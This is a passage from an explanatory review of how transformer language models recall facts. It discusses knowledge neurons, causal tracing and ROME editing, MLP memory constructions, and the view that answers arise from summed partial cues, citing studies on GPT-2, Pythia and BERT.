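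On average, 4.13 neurons per fact remained. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 neurons, compared with 0.09 for facts about different relations. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues instead chose neurons only for being highly active, both interventions changed the probability by less than 1.5%.

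This is nearly the opposite of Balogh's result, in which zeroing the top neurons helped the answer and eight of them scored highly on almost every prompt. The paraphrase condition can't explain the difference, because neurons that score highly on every prompt would pass it. BERT may be organised differently from the model Balogh studied. Balogh also took 20 neurons from a single layer, whereas Dai and colleagues took about four from the whole model, so the two studies may have picked different kinds of neuron.

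The effects in BERT are also smaller than the term "knowledge neuron" suggests. A 29% drop takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, so most of the support for the answer came from elsewhere. Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by rewriting the values of about four neurons, subtracting the old answer's word vector and adding eight times the new one's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they rewrote random neurons. The selected neurons clearly matter, but they are probably not the only place where BERT stores a fact.

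### Tracing a fact to the subject's name

Dai and colleagues measured neurons only at the blank, where the answer appears. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched every position in the prompt. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs GPT-2 XL three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

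1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers store all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore a single stored state, and measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state recovered up to 8.7 points. The largest recovery was at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, well before the word the model has to predict. Restoring the output of a single MLP layer at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention layer.

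A state could have this effect only because it passes the subject's name along undamaged. Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring a state while holding the later MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so the model needed the later MLPs to turn the restored name into information it could use. States in higher layers hardly depended on the later MLPs. Holding the attention layers fixed produced no such difference between low and high layers.

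From this they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention copies the result to the end of the prompt. The evidence for this location is good, but the evidence that the MLPs add "Seattle" in particular is weaker. The same trace could come from a layer that only identified which landmark the tokens name and left the city to a later component.

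Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined what the model does between the name and the answer. They blocked attention between chosen positions, layer by layer, to find out when information has to move. They describe recall in three steps:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the subject. At the last token of its name they add many of its attributes, including ones the prompt does not ask about.
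2. Information about the relation, such as "is the capital of", moves to the final position.
3. Attention at the final position extracts the requested attribute from the enriched subject.

In this model the last MLP doesn't need to retrieve anything, since the answer reaches the final position through attention. Balogh believes the same about GPT-2 Small. The two accounts can therefore be compatible on the last layer, and they differ over how the answer became available to attention. Geva, Bastings and colleagues also found that the extracting heads often have subject–attribute links in their own weights, as does the layer 9 head that Lv and colleagues examined in GPT-2 Small. So even in the strongest version of the retrieval account, MLPs do not do all of the retrieving.

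### What a successful edit shows

Meng and colleagues also tried to write a new fact into the place they had found. Their method, ROME, treats the output weights of one MLP layer as a matrix $W$ that turns a pattern of neuron activity $u$ into an output $Wu$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they record the activity $u$ at the last token of "Space Needle" and choose a new output $v_*$. They then change the weights to

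$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wu)\,(C^{-1}u)^\top}{(C^{-1}u)^\top u}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $u$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the layer now produces the new output for the Space Needle. The update uses the matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, to limit the change for common activity patterns, so that other subjects keep roughly the output they had. Meng and colleagues treat the whole activity pattern as the key, whereas Dai and colleagues looked for a few neurons per fact.

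On a standard test with 10,000 records, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did so 99.6% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence about where facts are stored. Meng and colleagues put more weight on a harder test with false statements. In that test, ROME's edits also worked on rephrased prompts and didn't affect other subjects, while each rival method failed at one or the other.

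If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, then editing that layer should work better than editing another. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that the layer where tracing locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit. This removes much of the support that ROME seemed to give to the tracing results.

This may be because ROME chooses $v_*$ by searching for an output vector that makes the complete model, including all the later layers, give the new answer. An edit can therefore succeed at any layer whose output the later layers can pass on, whether or not the old fact was stored there. The edit may also add a stronger association that outweighs the old one but leaves it intact elsewhere. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, tracing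 and editing needn't agree on a layer, but a successful edit would then show only that a layer can store the fact.

The main criticism of the knowledge neuron thesis came from Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*. They call the thesis an oversimplification at best. They found that the methods used to edit facts can also change how a model handles grammar, such as the agreement between a determiner and its noun. A preference for "these books" over "these book" is not a fact about the world. They conclude that MLP weights store complex patterns of text that do not amount to knowledge, and that an explanation of factual recall has to include attention and the structure of the layers.

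This is a serious objection to the word "knowledge" but a weaker one to the idea of retrieval. A neuron that matches "France" and "capital" and adds "Paris" retrieves an association in the relevant sense, even if the neuron next to it handles plural nouns in the same way. The earlier results on phrases and topics also suggested this. The objection is stronger against the claim that each fact has its own few neurons, because a method that finds "knowledge neurons" for grammar is probably finding any neurons that influence a particular word.

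### Athletes and their sports

*Fact Finding*, a series of posts that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2023, is the most detailed study of retrieval in a real model. The team studied one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. A surname like "Jordan" is seldom enough to identify the athlete, so the model has to combine at least two tokens to find the sport. The prompts had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", after one worked example about golf. The team used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. The model gave the right sport a probability above 50% for every athlete.

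Working backward from the answer, the team found that few components directly affected which sport the model predicted. The most important was attention head 20 in layer 16, which mostly attended from the end of the prompt to the last token of the athlete's name. The team built a simple linear classifier, with no training, from that head's weights and the vocabulary vectors for the three sports. It identified the right sport for 98% of the athletes when applied to the residual stream at the last name token. The stream there therefore already contained the sport in a form that one linear step could extract.

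When the same classifier was applied at earlier layers, its accuracy reached about 90% by layer 6 and levelled off around layer 8. Accuracy fell only slightly when the input was just the athlete's name. This agrees with the enrichment step described by Geva, Bastings and colleagues, because the model finds the sport before it processes any question about it.

The team then simplified the early layers. The attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the name's tokens together at the last one. From layer 2 on, replacing every attention output with its average did little harm, which left a plain stack of MLP layers. With these simplifications, the classifier was right for 85% of athletes when the team stopped at layer 6, and for up to 94% when they included more layers. Guessing among three sports would give about 33%. So most of the conversion from name to sport happens in the MLPs of layers 2 to 6.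 It happens without attention, so these MLPs are not merely strengthening an answer that attention has brought in from elsewhere.

This is the best evidence that MLPs retrieve facts in a trained language model, but it covers only one type of fact with three possible answers. The researchers chose only athletes whose sport the model got right, and they note that this selection may have let in some lucky guesses. Name tokens alone also carry some information about the sport, which may explain part of the accuracy.

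The attempt to explain the lookup neuron by neuron failed, and the researchers largely gave up after six or seven months of full-time work. One hypothesis was that single neurons respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together and push directly toward basketball. But the neurons that pushed toward the sport received input that already depended on the combination, so earlier neurons had done some of the combining. Another hypothesis was that the first few MLPs turn each name into an arbitrary code that later MLPs look up. An arbitrary code should carry no information about the sport, yet the sport became easier to extract at every step through layers 2 to 4.

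They think that the task itself may be the obstacle. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out what George Brett plays, so there is no rule to learn and no meaningful intermediate step to find. The five layers have about 50,000 neurons between them, and training can spread 1,500 unrelated facts over them in a huge number of ways. If that's right, it also weakens an inference from Balogh's work, because the roughly 3,040 neurons without clear roles in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small could hold associations and still look like noise when examined one at a time.

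### MLPs built to hold facts

Some theorists construct MLPs that are known to store facts and study how they do it. One reason is that storing one fact per neuron is very wasteful. Picking one answer out of $F$ takes $\log_2 F$ bits, so a list of $F$ facts with $F$ possible answers takes $F \log_2 F$ bits, or about 1.7 million bits for 100,000 facts. A neuron in GPT-2 Small has 1,536 input and output weights, so storing 100,000 facts in separate neurons would take about 154 million weights, more than the whole model has. Experiments suggest that trained models come close to the efficient rate, with the number of parameters growing in proportion to $F \log F$.

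Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, showed that shallow transformers can come near this rate. In November 2025, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford's Hazy Research lab reached it with a different construction, described in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*. They split the MLP into an encoder, which turns each subject vector into a short code, and a decoder, which expands the code into the answer's vector. To get a one-layer transformer to use this MLP reliably, they had to change the architecture, including by removing the residual connections. Without those, no information can bypass the MLP, and an answer can't build up a lead that the MLP only needs to enlarge. The transformer still recalled over 99% of the facts in a synthetic test, so an MLP can retrieve facts on its own.

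The group simplified the design in July 2026. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, build an MLP with two random input matrices $A$ and $G$, and define $\phi(x) = (Ax) \odot (Gx)$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The output weights come straight from the list of facts, without any training. For an input $q$ the layer produces

$$\text{MLP}(q) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} v_i\, K(s_i, q), \qquad K(s_i, q) = \phi(s_i)\cdot\phi(q)$$

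where $s_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th subject and $v_i$ that of its answer. The function $K$ measures how similar the input is to each stored subject. If the input is "France", the term for France is large and the others are small, so the output is mostly "Paris" with a little of every other answer mixed in. "Hebbian" is an old name for memories that store pairs by adding up products like these.

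The small leftover terms limit how much the layer can hold. Garcia and colleagues prove that, for evenly spread vectors, the smallest margin for any stored fact is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m\,d}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of neurons, $d$ the length of the vectors and $C$ a constant. The margin stays positive as long as $m d$, and therefore the number of parameters, grows in proportion to $F \log F$. In practice, the best version of the construction needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained on the same facts.

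Inside a transformer, recall became reliable only when the margin was well above zero, because attention passes the MLP a noisy version of the subject's vector. With a margin that large, the group could edit facts by replacing the whole MLP. In a one-layer model that had learned which author wrote which book, they changed 10% of the facts this way and scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that combines whether the edits succeed, whether they leave other facts unchanged, and whether they hold for paraphrased prompts. The best existing editing method scored 0.550.

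Garcia and colleagues also prove that one can rewrite any MLP as a Hebbian memory. The proof is a single line of algebra. If the outputs are $y_i = B\phi(x_i)$ for some set of inputs and $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$, then

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_i y_i\, \phi(x_i)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z) = B\,\hat\Sigma\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z) = B\phi(z)$$

which is the original MLP, provided that $\hat\Sigma$ has an inverse. This is useful for calculating how much an MLP can store, but it doesn't help to decide between retrieval and amplification, because the same algebra applies to a layer made entirely of neurons like C in the toy example.

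The constructions show what an MLP can do, but they don't establish how trained MLPs work. Garcia, Liu and colleagues' shorter account of the work, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, lists understanding the MLPs of pretrained language models as the next step.

### Facts in the subject's own vector

All of these constructions take the vectors for subjects and answers as given, and store the links between them in the MLP. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, let the model learn the vectors as well, and reached a different solution. For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, such as birthplace and occupation, they prove that a one-layer transformer can answer every question about them with vectors of length $6R\log N + 1$ and an MLP whose width grows only as $R \log N$. An MLP of that width is far too small to contain $N R$ separate facts.

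The facts are stored in the subjects' vectors. Each vector has one block per relation, which holds a code for the answer, and the MLP passes on only the block the prompt asks for. Suppose $b$ is one binary digit of the birthplace code, and $r$ is 1 if the prompt asks for a birthplace and 0 if it doesn't. A neuron that computes $b + r - 1$, and outputs 0 when the result is negative, outputs $b$ when the prompt asks for a birthplace and 0 otherwise. The same neuron works for every subject. The total number of parameters is about the same as if the MLP stored the facts, because the table of subject vectors stores them instead.

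Training finds solutions of this sort. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, with random answers, so the model could not infer them. When the model could learn its vectors, a length of 128 was enough to memorise all the facts. When the vectors were frozen at random values, 16 relations required a length of at least 512. To test the MLP's role, they froze a trained MLP, drew a new set of random facts and wrote those facts into the subject vectors by a formula. The frozen MLP answered a substantial share of the new questions without further training, which an MLP that had stored the old facts could not have done.

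Ravfogel and colleagues shrank the vectors until the model could no longer store all the facts, and found that 78% to 84% of its errors gave a different fact about the right subject, such as the person's occupation instead of their birthplace. By chance, this would happen in 0.37% of errors. Among models with about the same accuracy, such answers made up 84% of errors when the vectors were learned and 39% when they were frozen. A model's wrong answers may therefore help show where it stores its facts, although nobody has yet tried this on a pretrained model.

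The evidence is thinner for pretrained models. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps in five of them, including Llama-3.1-8B, from the residual stream at the last token of a subject's name to the vocabulary vector of the right answer. On facts the model knew from a Wikipedia-based benchmark, the maps from the best layer ranked the right word first 53% to 55% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would score 14% to 18%. The signal was weaker in the input vectors and strongest around three quarters of the way through the model. These results show that attributes are present in a linearly readable form at the end of the subject's name, but not that the model uses them.

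The geometric solution also scales poorly with the number of steps in a question. To answer a two-step question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" at once, a model would need the subject's vector to hold the answers to all $R^2$ combinations of relations. With 16 relations and three steps, there are 4,096 combinations. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the alternative is to store the facts in the network's weights, for example in an MLP with a width proportional to $N R$. Real models have many layers and answer many kinds of question, so they may well use both methods.

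An MLP that selects among answers already in the residual stream doesn't fit neatly into either the retrieval or the amplification view. Unlike a retrieving layer, it could not supply "Paris" if every trace of the answer had been removed from the stream. It also doesn't enlarge an existing lead. Before the MLP acts, the vector for France may hold "Paris", "euro" and "French" with equal strength, and "Paris" comes out ahead only because of how the MLP combines that vector with the question. A researcher relying on the logit lens could mistake this selection for retrieval. The subject's vector may encode the answer in a form the lens doesn't decode, and "Paris" would then first become visible after the MLP.

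GPT-2 Small may do something like this with capitals. Lv and colleagues found that the MLP in layer 10 pushes toward capitals in general, which is closer to selection than to looking up Paris. "France" is also a single token, so its own vector can hold the capital from the start. "Michael Jordan" is two tokens, so the early layers must first build a vector for the name. In Pythia, the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 build that vector and supply the associations that any later selection depends on.

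## The view that the answer is a sum of partial cues

In Pythia 2.8B, the early MLPs put an athlete's sport into the residual stream at the last token of the name. The model still has to move the sport to the end of the prompt and rank it above the athlete's other attributes. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda studied this later step in the same model in *Summing Up the Facts*. They conclude that several components do this together. Each supports the right answer along with many wrong ones, and the right answer wins because all of them support it.

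They wrote 106 prompts by hand about ten relations, such as the sport a person plays, the country a landmark is in, and the capital of a country. They kept only prompts for which the right answer's logit was among the model's ten highest, and it was usually the highest. They repeated parts of the analysis on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B. For each prompt they listed two kinds of wrong answer. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, one list had other facts about the tower ("Paris", "iron") and the other had other countries ("Pakistan", "China"). Comparing the right answer with only one wrong answer could have hidden partial cues.

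Every logit in a transformer is a sum, so it would be trivial to say only that contributions add up. Chughtai and colleagues make a stronger claim with three conditions:

1. Several components independently raise the right answer's logit, measured against the average over the vocabulary.
2. These components differ in which other words they promote.
3. Their sum favours the right answer even where single components rank another word first.

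Proponents of this view give the example of a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the multiples of 6, or it could combine two tests, neither of which checks for divisibility by 6 on its own. It would add 1 if the number is divisible by 2, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, subtract 1.5, and answer "yes" if the total is positive. The number 4 scores −0.5 and the number 6 scores 0.5.

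### The four mechanisms

| Mechanism | What it reads | What it promotes | Share of the right answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | the subject's name | facts about the subject, whether or not the prompt asks for them | 18% |
| Relation heads | the words that state the relation | many answers of the requested kind | 24% |
| Mixed heads | both | the right answer, and others of both kinds | 27% |
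| MLP layers at the final position | the stream at that position | many answers of the requested kind | 30% |

The first three are kinds of attention head. The shares count only support for the answer and leave out several components that pushed against it. Lv and colleagues found that the last layers of GPT-2 Small can push strongly against the answer.

The question has little effect on subject heads. One of them, in layer 22, supports "basketball" and no other sport, and it attends to "Michael Jordan" regardless of the question about him. Another, in layer 21, produces the sports that athletes play, and when Chughtai and colleagues applied it to the Colosseum, it produced "fight".

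Relation heads have the opposite weakness. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the strongest relation head promotes "territory", "countries" and "England", with "France" in eleventh place. The MLP layers promote an even wider range. On the same prompt, their summed output promotes "Niger" most strongly, followed by "Burk", the first token of "Burkina Faso". The MLPs promote some countries more than others, but this pattern hardly changes with the landmark.

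### Splitting a head's output by source

Direct logit attribution treats an attention head as one unit, so it can't show whether a head's support for "Italy" comes from "Colosseum" or from "country". Chughtai and colleagues extended it by using the fact that a head's output is itself a sum over the positions it reads:

$$f^{h} = \sum_{k} A_k\, x_k W_V W_O$$

Here $A_k$ is the share of attention that the final position gives to position $k$, and these shares add up to 1. The vector $x_k$ is the normalised residual stream at position $k$, and $W_V W_O$ are the head's fixed weights, which map its input to its output. Position $k$ therefore contributes $A_k\,(x_k W_V W_O)\cdot t_w$ to the logit of word $w$. Adding these terms over the subject's tokens gives the subject's contribution through that head, and adding them over the relation's tokens gives the relation's contribution.

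They sorted the heads by the ratio of the two contributions, averaged over all prompts about a relation. A head is a subject head if the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation's tokens, a relation head if the relation's tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the subject's, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that the cut-off of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

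The split is useful for understanding a mixed head in layer 22 on the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The relation's words contribute 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball" through this head. The name contributes 0.40 to "basketball", 0.35 to "football" and less to "games". The head's total is 1.43 for "basketball" and 1.35 for "games", so the name moves "basketball" ahead of "games".

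A serious weakness of the split is that information about the subject can move to the relation's tokens before the head reads them, and it then counts as the relation's contribution. In the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" is the top word one mixed head in layer 23 draws from the relation's words. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked earlier relation words from attending to "Colosseum", "Italy" fell to sixteenth, so much of the apparent cue from "country" had come from "Colosseum".

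### "The Colosseum is in the country of"

This table uses invented numbers to show how the sum works. The subject's cue favours words associated with the Colosseum, and the relation's cue favours countries.

| Invented logits | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue from "Colosseum" | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Cue from "country" | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each cue alone ranks "Italy" second, one logit behind the leader. If these were the only three words, the cue from "Colosseum" would give "Rome" a probability of 71% and "Italy" 26%. Adding the cues puts "Italy" one logit ahead of both rivals, with a probability of 58%. Doubling both cues doubles the margin and raises the probability to 79%. Softmax turns a moderate margin into a large difference in probability, so a model can do well by adding several crude cues. This may be why the model can answer correctly despite so much support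 for wrong answers.

The real model behaves much like this. For this prompt, Pythia 2.8B ranks "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third, so the closest alternatives are a wrong country and the city where the Colosseum stands. Individual heads also differ in which answer they raise most. The mixed head in layer 23 adds 1.26 to "Italy" and 0.94 to "Rome", while one in layer 26 adds 1.07 to "Italy" and 1.21 to "Rome". Together they add 2.33 to "Italy" and 2.14 to "Rome".

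Chughtai and colleagues tested whether all four mechanisms matter by removing each one's direct contribution to the logits and measuring the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. They removed only the direct contribution because later components often compensate when an earlier one is missing. The table converts their losses into typical probabilities (geometric means).

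| Direct contribution removed | Country of a landmark | Sport of an athlete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 51% |
| Subject heads | 17% | 45% |
| Relation heads | 1.6% | 9% |
| Mixed heads | 9% | 5% |
| MLP layers | 21% | 2% |

Every removal hurts performance, but some mechanisms matter much more than others, and their order of importance changes with the relation. Removing the subject heads has little effect for sports, probably because mixed heads also read the athlete's name. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only seven landmark prompts and fifteen athlete prompts.

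### When the wording supplies the answer

Both cues are necessary in the Colosseum prompt, but in other prompts a single cue is strong enough that the rest hardly matter. Saynova and colleagues found such cases among the 1,209 facts that earlier work had treated as recalled by GPT-2 XL. Two of these prompts can be completed with almost no information about the person they describe. One says that the person professionally plays the sport of "ice", and the answer is "hockey". The other says that the person's expertise is in the field of "quantum", and the answer is "physics".

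They checked this by adding noise to the subject's name, as in causal tracing, and measuring how far the answer's probability fell. The probability rose for 22 of the 1,209 prompts and fell by less than 40% for another 37, including the two above. The drop tended to be smaller when the wording gave the answer away (a rank correlation of −0.41). Of the 510 facts that the model may have completed by a shortcut, 335 involved only the wording, 155 only the person's name and 20 both.

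Their method for separating such cases is called PRISM. It sorts a model's predictions into four scenarios, and Saynova and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B:

- **Generic language modelling.** The continuation isn't a fact at all. The samples are sentences from Wikipedia, cut off before an ordinary word.
- **Guesswork.** The model gives an answer of the right kind, but the answer changes when the question is rephrased. GPT-2 XL completes "Joseph Clay was originally from" with "Ohio", for example, though the right answer is Philadelphia.
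- **Heuristics.** The answer is stable, but the subject is invented, so the model can't have learned the fact. GPT-2 XL makes "Serok Nuvrome" a citizen of Ukraine because of the name, and "Balo Windhair" a citizen of Canada because that is what the phrasing tends to elicit.
- **Exact recall.** The answer is right and stable, the subject's Wikipedia page is popular, and no shortcut predicts the answer.

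An answer counts as stable if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. Saynova and colleagues detect shortcuts from the wording by replacing the subject with "he", "she" or "it" and checking whether the answer is still among the top ten. They detect shortcuts from a name by asking the model which country or city the name is common in. A last filter detects answers that repeat part of the subject, such as "Sal" for the capital "San Salcos".

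They then looked inside the models with causal tracing. In a second experiment, they blocked attention from the final position to chosen words in a window of nine layers. The results below are for GPT-2 XL.

| Scenario | Samples | Where restoring a state helped most | Drop when blocking the subject | Drop when blocking other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 1,322 | middle MLP layers, last token of the name | 80% | 15–45% |
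| Guesswork | 3,282 | late layers, last token of the prompt | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | 8,352 | no clear location | none | 20% |
| Generic text | 1,000 | late layers, last token of the prompt | 7% | 50% |

Only exact recall shows the pattern that Meng and colleagues took as evidence that the middle MLPs store facts. An equal mixture of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork still reproduced that pattern, although two thirds of the samples did not show it on their own. An average over many correct completions can therefore suggest that a model generally recalls facts when it does so in only a minority of cases. A small classifier can also identify the scenarios from the tracing results alone with 72% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

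In the other three scenarios, Saynova and colleagues attribute more of the prediction to late MLP layers at the last token. They suggest that in the guesswork scenario these layers use information about both the subject and the relation to promote an answer that is not yet in the model's top three. Balogh's layer 11 is similarly late in GPT-2 Small. This fits the idea that the last MLP helps most when the model is not recalling a fact, although "late" covers several of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers.

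PRISM's exact-recall samples for GPT-2 XL come from only 191 facts. Its filters also miss some shortcuts, since the model was confident about invented subjects in 1,771 cases where no filter detected one. In some of these, it associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. When Saynova and colleagues repeated the tracing on predictions with low probability, the last token mattered more, so some differences between scenarios may reflect the model's confidence.

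### "Second" and "Tor" as familiar phrases

PRISM can't classify Balogh's prompts, because its templates begin with a subject and cover only seven relations, but its test for shortcuts in the wording is easy to apply to them. Replacing "light" with "it" gives a prompt such as "It travels at 300,000 km per". "Second" would very probably still be among the model's top ten predictions, since there are few units of time and the number appears in many texts about the speed of light. The completion then wouldn't count as exact recall under PRISM, even if the model has learned the speed of light.

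In "created by Linus", the prediction depends mostly on "Linus". "Linus Torvalds" is common in text about software, so "Linus" alone makes "Tor" a likely next token. It also makes "Pauling" likely, after the chemist Linus Pauling, but "created" and any mention of software would favor "Torvalds". On this view, the model needs no link between an operating system and its author. "Abraham" followed by "Lincoln" may be a purer case, since "Lincoln" is the top prediction from layer 0.

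In the same 160-prompt test, Balogh also added up the output vectors of the roughly 3,040 unnamed neurons without weighting them by how active the neurons were. In that sum, "second" ranked 244th and "Tor" 2,551st. Weighting by activity moved both to first place. So these neurons don't simply push toward "Tor" on every prompt, and something in this particular prompt activates the right ones.

The last MLP could be responding to "Linus" or to a trace of "Tor" that earlier layers have written. If it is responding to "Linus", it is retrieving the continuation of a phrase from its own weights. Saynova and colleagues use "memorisation" only for facts held in an abstract form, not for exact strings of text, and their four scenarios have no separate place for a memorised phrase. A retrieving layer and an amplifying one are hardest to tell apart on a tightly worded prompt, because a memorised phrase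 and an earlier prediction both lead to the same word.

### When one cue outweighs the others

If the answer is a sum of cues, a strong enough wrong cue should override the fact. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested this by contradicting facts the models had learned. For example, they stated that the capital of Poland was London, then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired 248 countries with wrong capitals to make 62,992 prompts, and recorded whether Pythia and GPT-2 models answered "Warsaw", learned in training, or "London", given in the prompt.

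Models relied on memory more often for countries that appear frequently in the training text, and larger models did so more than smaller ones. They were also less likely to accept a wrong capital if it was a frequently mentioned city. For example, they accepted Palikir, in Micronesia, as another country's capital more readily than Beijing.

Yu and colleagues then used direct logit attribution to find heads that favour one answer over the other. In Pythia 1.4B, one head in layer 15 consistently supported the memorised capital. Multiplying the head's output, one term of the sum, by −0.7 made it work against that capital, and the model then gave the capital from the prompt 88% of the time and the memorised one 4% of the time. Pushing the model toward the memorised answer was harder, and the head turned out to promote geographical words in general, not particular capitals.

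In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families. The effect of model size held up on average, but the effect of a country's frequency appeared in only 17 models and was absent in the largest, Qwen3 32B. The wording of the question had a much larger effect. Qwen3 14B never preferred the memorised capital when the prompt asked for it in a question-and-answer format, but preferred it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". The abstract gives a maximum change of 80 points, but the detailed results include this 95-point change. In the GPT-2 models, wording changed the preference by only 7 to 16 points.

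Adding cues together could produce a change this large without changing the facts the model has stored. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the memorised capital trails by 2 logits on average and that the margin varies across countries with a standard deviation of 1. The memorised capital then wins for about 2% of countries. If "of course" adds 4 logits to its margin for every country, it wins for about 98%. The result would be the same if "of course" switched the model from using the prompt to retrieving the memorised capital, so the 95-point change alone isn't evidence for a sum over a switch.

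Other experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues are harder to explain with fixed cues. Stating the false capital twice raised the Pythia models' preference for it to between 85% and 97%, as one would expect if each statement adds support. Writing that the capital is *not* London made little difference to the smallest Pythia, so merely mentioning "London" seems to have favoured it. The largest Pythia shifted 42 points toward the memorised answer. But inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia 2.8B's use of the false capital from 29% to 93% and lowered it by 39 points in the base version of Ministral 3B. The paragraph contained no information about capitals, so it must have changed how strongly the models weighted the other cues.

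A 2025 study by Li and colleagues found that attention heads favouring the prompt and heads favouring memory can switch roles when the conflict between prompt and memory changes slightly. The effect of changing several heads at once didn't always equal the sum of their separate effects. The final logits are still a sum, but the terms depend on one another, and a cue measured on one prompt may have a different size on another.

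### Knowledge overshadowing

A dominant cue can cause a mistake even when it is true. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe prompts that state several conditions, some of which overshadow the others. Suppose a prompt asks for a woman who won a prize that mostly men have won. The name of the prize supports the famous male winners, and "woman" may be too weak a cue to bring a female winner to the top, in which case the sum of the two cues selects a man. They found that such errors become more common as the popular condition becomes more frequent relative to the unpopular one in the training data, and as the description of the popular condition gets longer.

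*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) puts this into a formula. If $P$ is how many times more frequent the dominant knowledge is, the rate of errors is

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Each doubling of $P$ adds the same amount to the error rate. This can only hold over a limited range, since an error rate can't fall below 0 or exceed 1. Formulas of the same form describe the length of the dominant text and the size of the model, with tests on Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on larger models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

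Summing partial cues could plausibly explain the logarithm in the formula. Suppose a phrase precedes the dominant answer 100 times in training and the rarer answer once. A model that matched these frequencies would give the dominant answer a lead of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 logits, from that phrase alone. The words that distinguish the rarer case would have to add more than 4.6 logits to reverse that lead. At 1,000 to 1, they would have to add more than 6.9. The lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio, as the error rate does in the formula.

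Larger models make more of these errors, even though they usually know more. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) explains that a larger model generalises faster from the dominant pattern and so extends it to cases where it doesn't apply.

### Amplification and retrieval within the sum

The additive account differs from amplification mainly in its first condition, that components contribute independently. An amplifying layer's contribution would depend on which answer was already ahead. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts with different subjects. The swap made no difference on average for sports, and it reduced the right answer's lead only slightly for countries. The outputs of relation heads in Pythia 2.8B therefore don't depend much on which answer is ahead. Swapping the MLP outputs at the final position also made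 no difference on average for sports, but it did for some other relations, and Chughtai and colleagues don't explain why.

This independence may not hold in larger models. In Pythia 6.9B, relation heads often favour the right answer. One in layer 26 supports "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while reading only the relation's words. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked those words from attending to the name, the head supported the same set of sports for everyone. An earlier head had evidently carried the sport to the word "sport", where the relation head read and strengthened it. This is close to amplification, although the head also promotes sports that are not already ahead.

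The additive account also includes retrieval, because subject heads can only read "basketball" at Jordan's name if earlier layers have put it there. One of the subject heads for sports, head 20 in layer 16, is the same head that Google DeepMind's team found to be most important when they traced athletes' sports back to the early MLPs. The two studies describe successive stages of one process in the same model. The accounts differ over the last stage. In a pure retrieval account, a head extracts just the requested fact, while in the additive account several heads and MLPs bring out many facts and the answer comes from their overlap.

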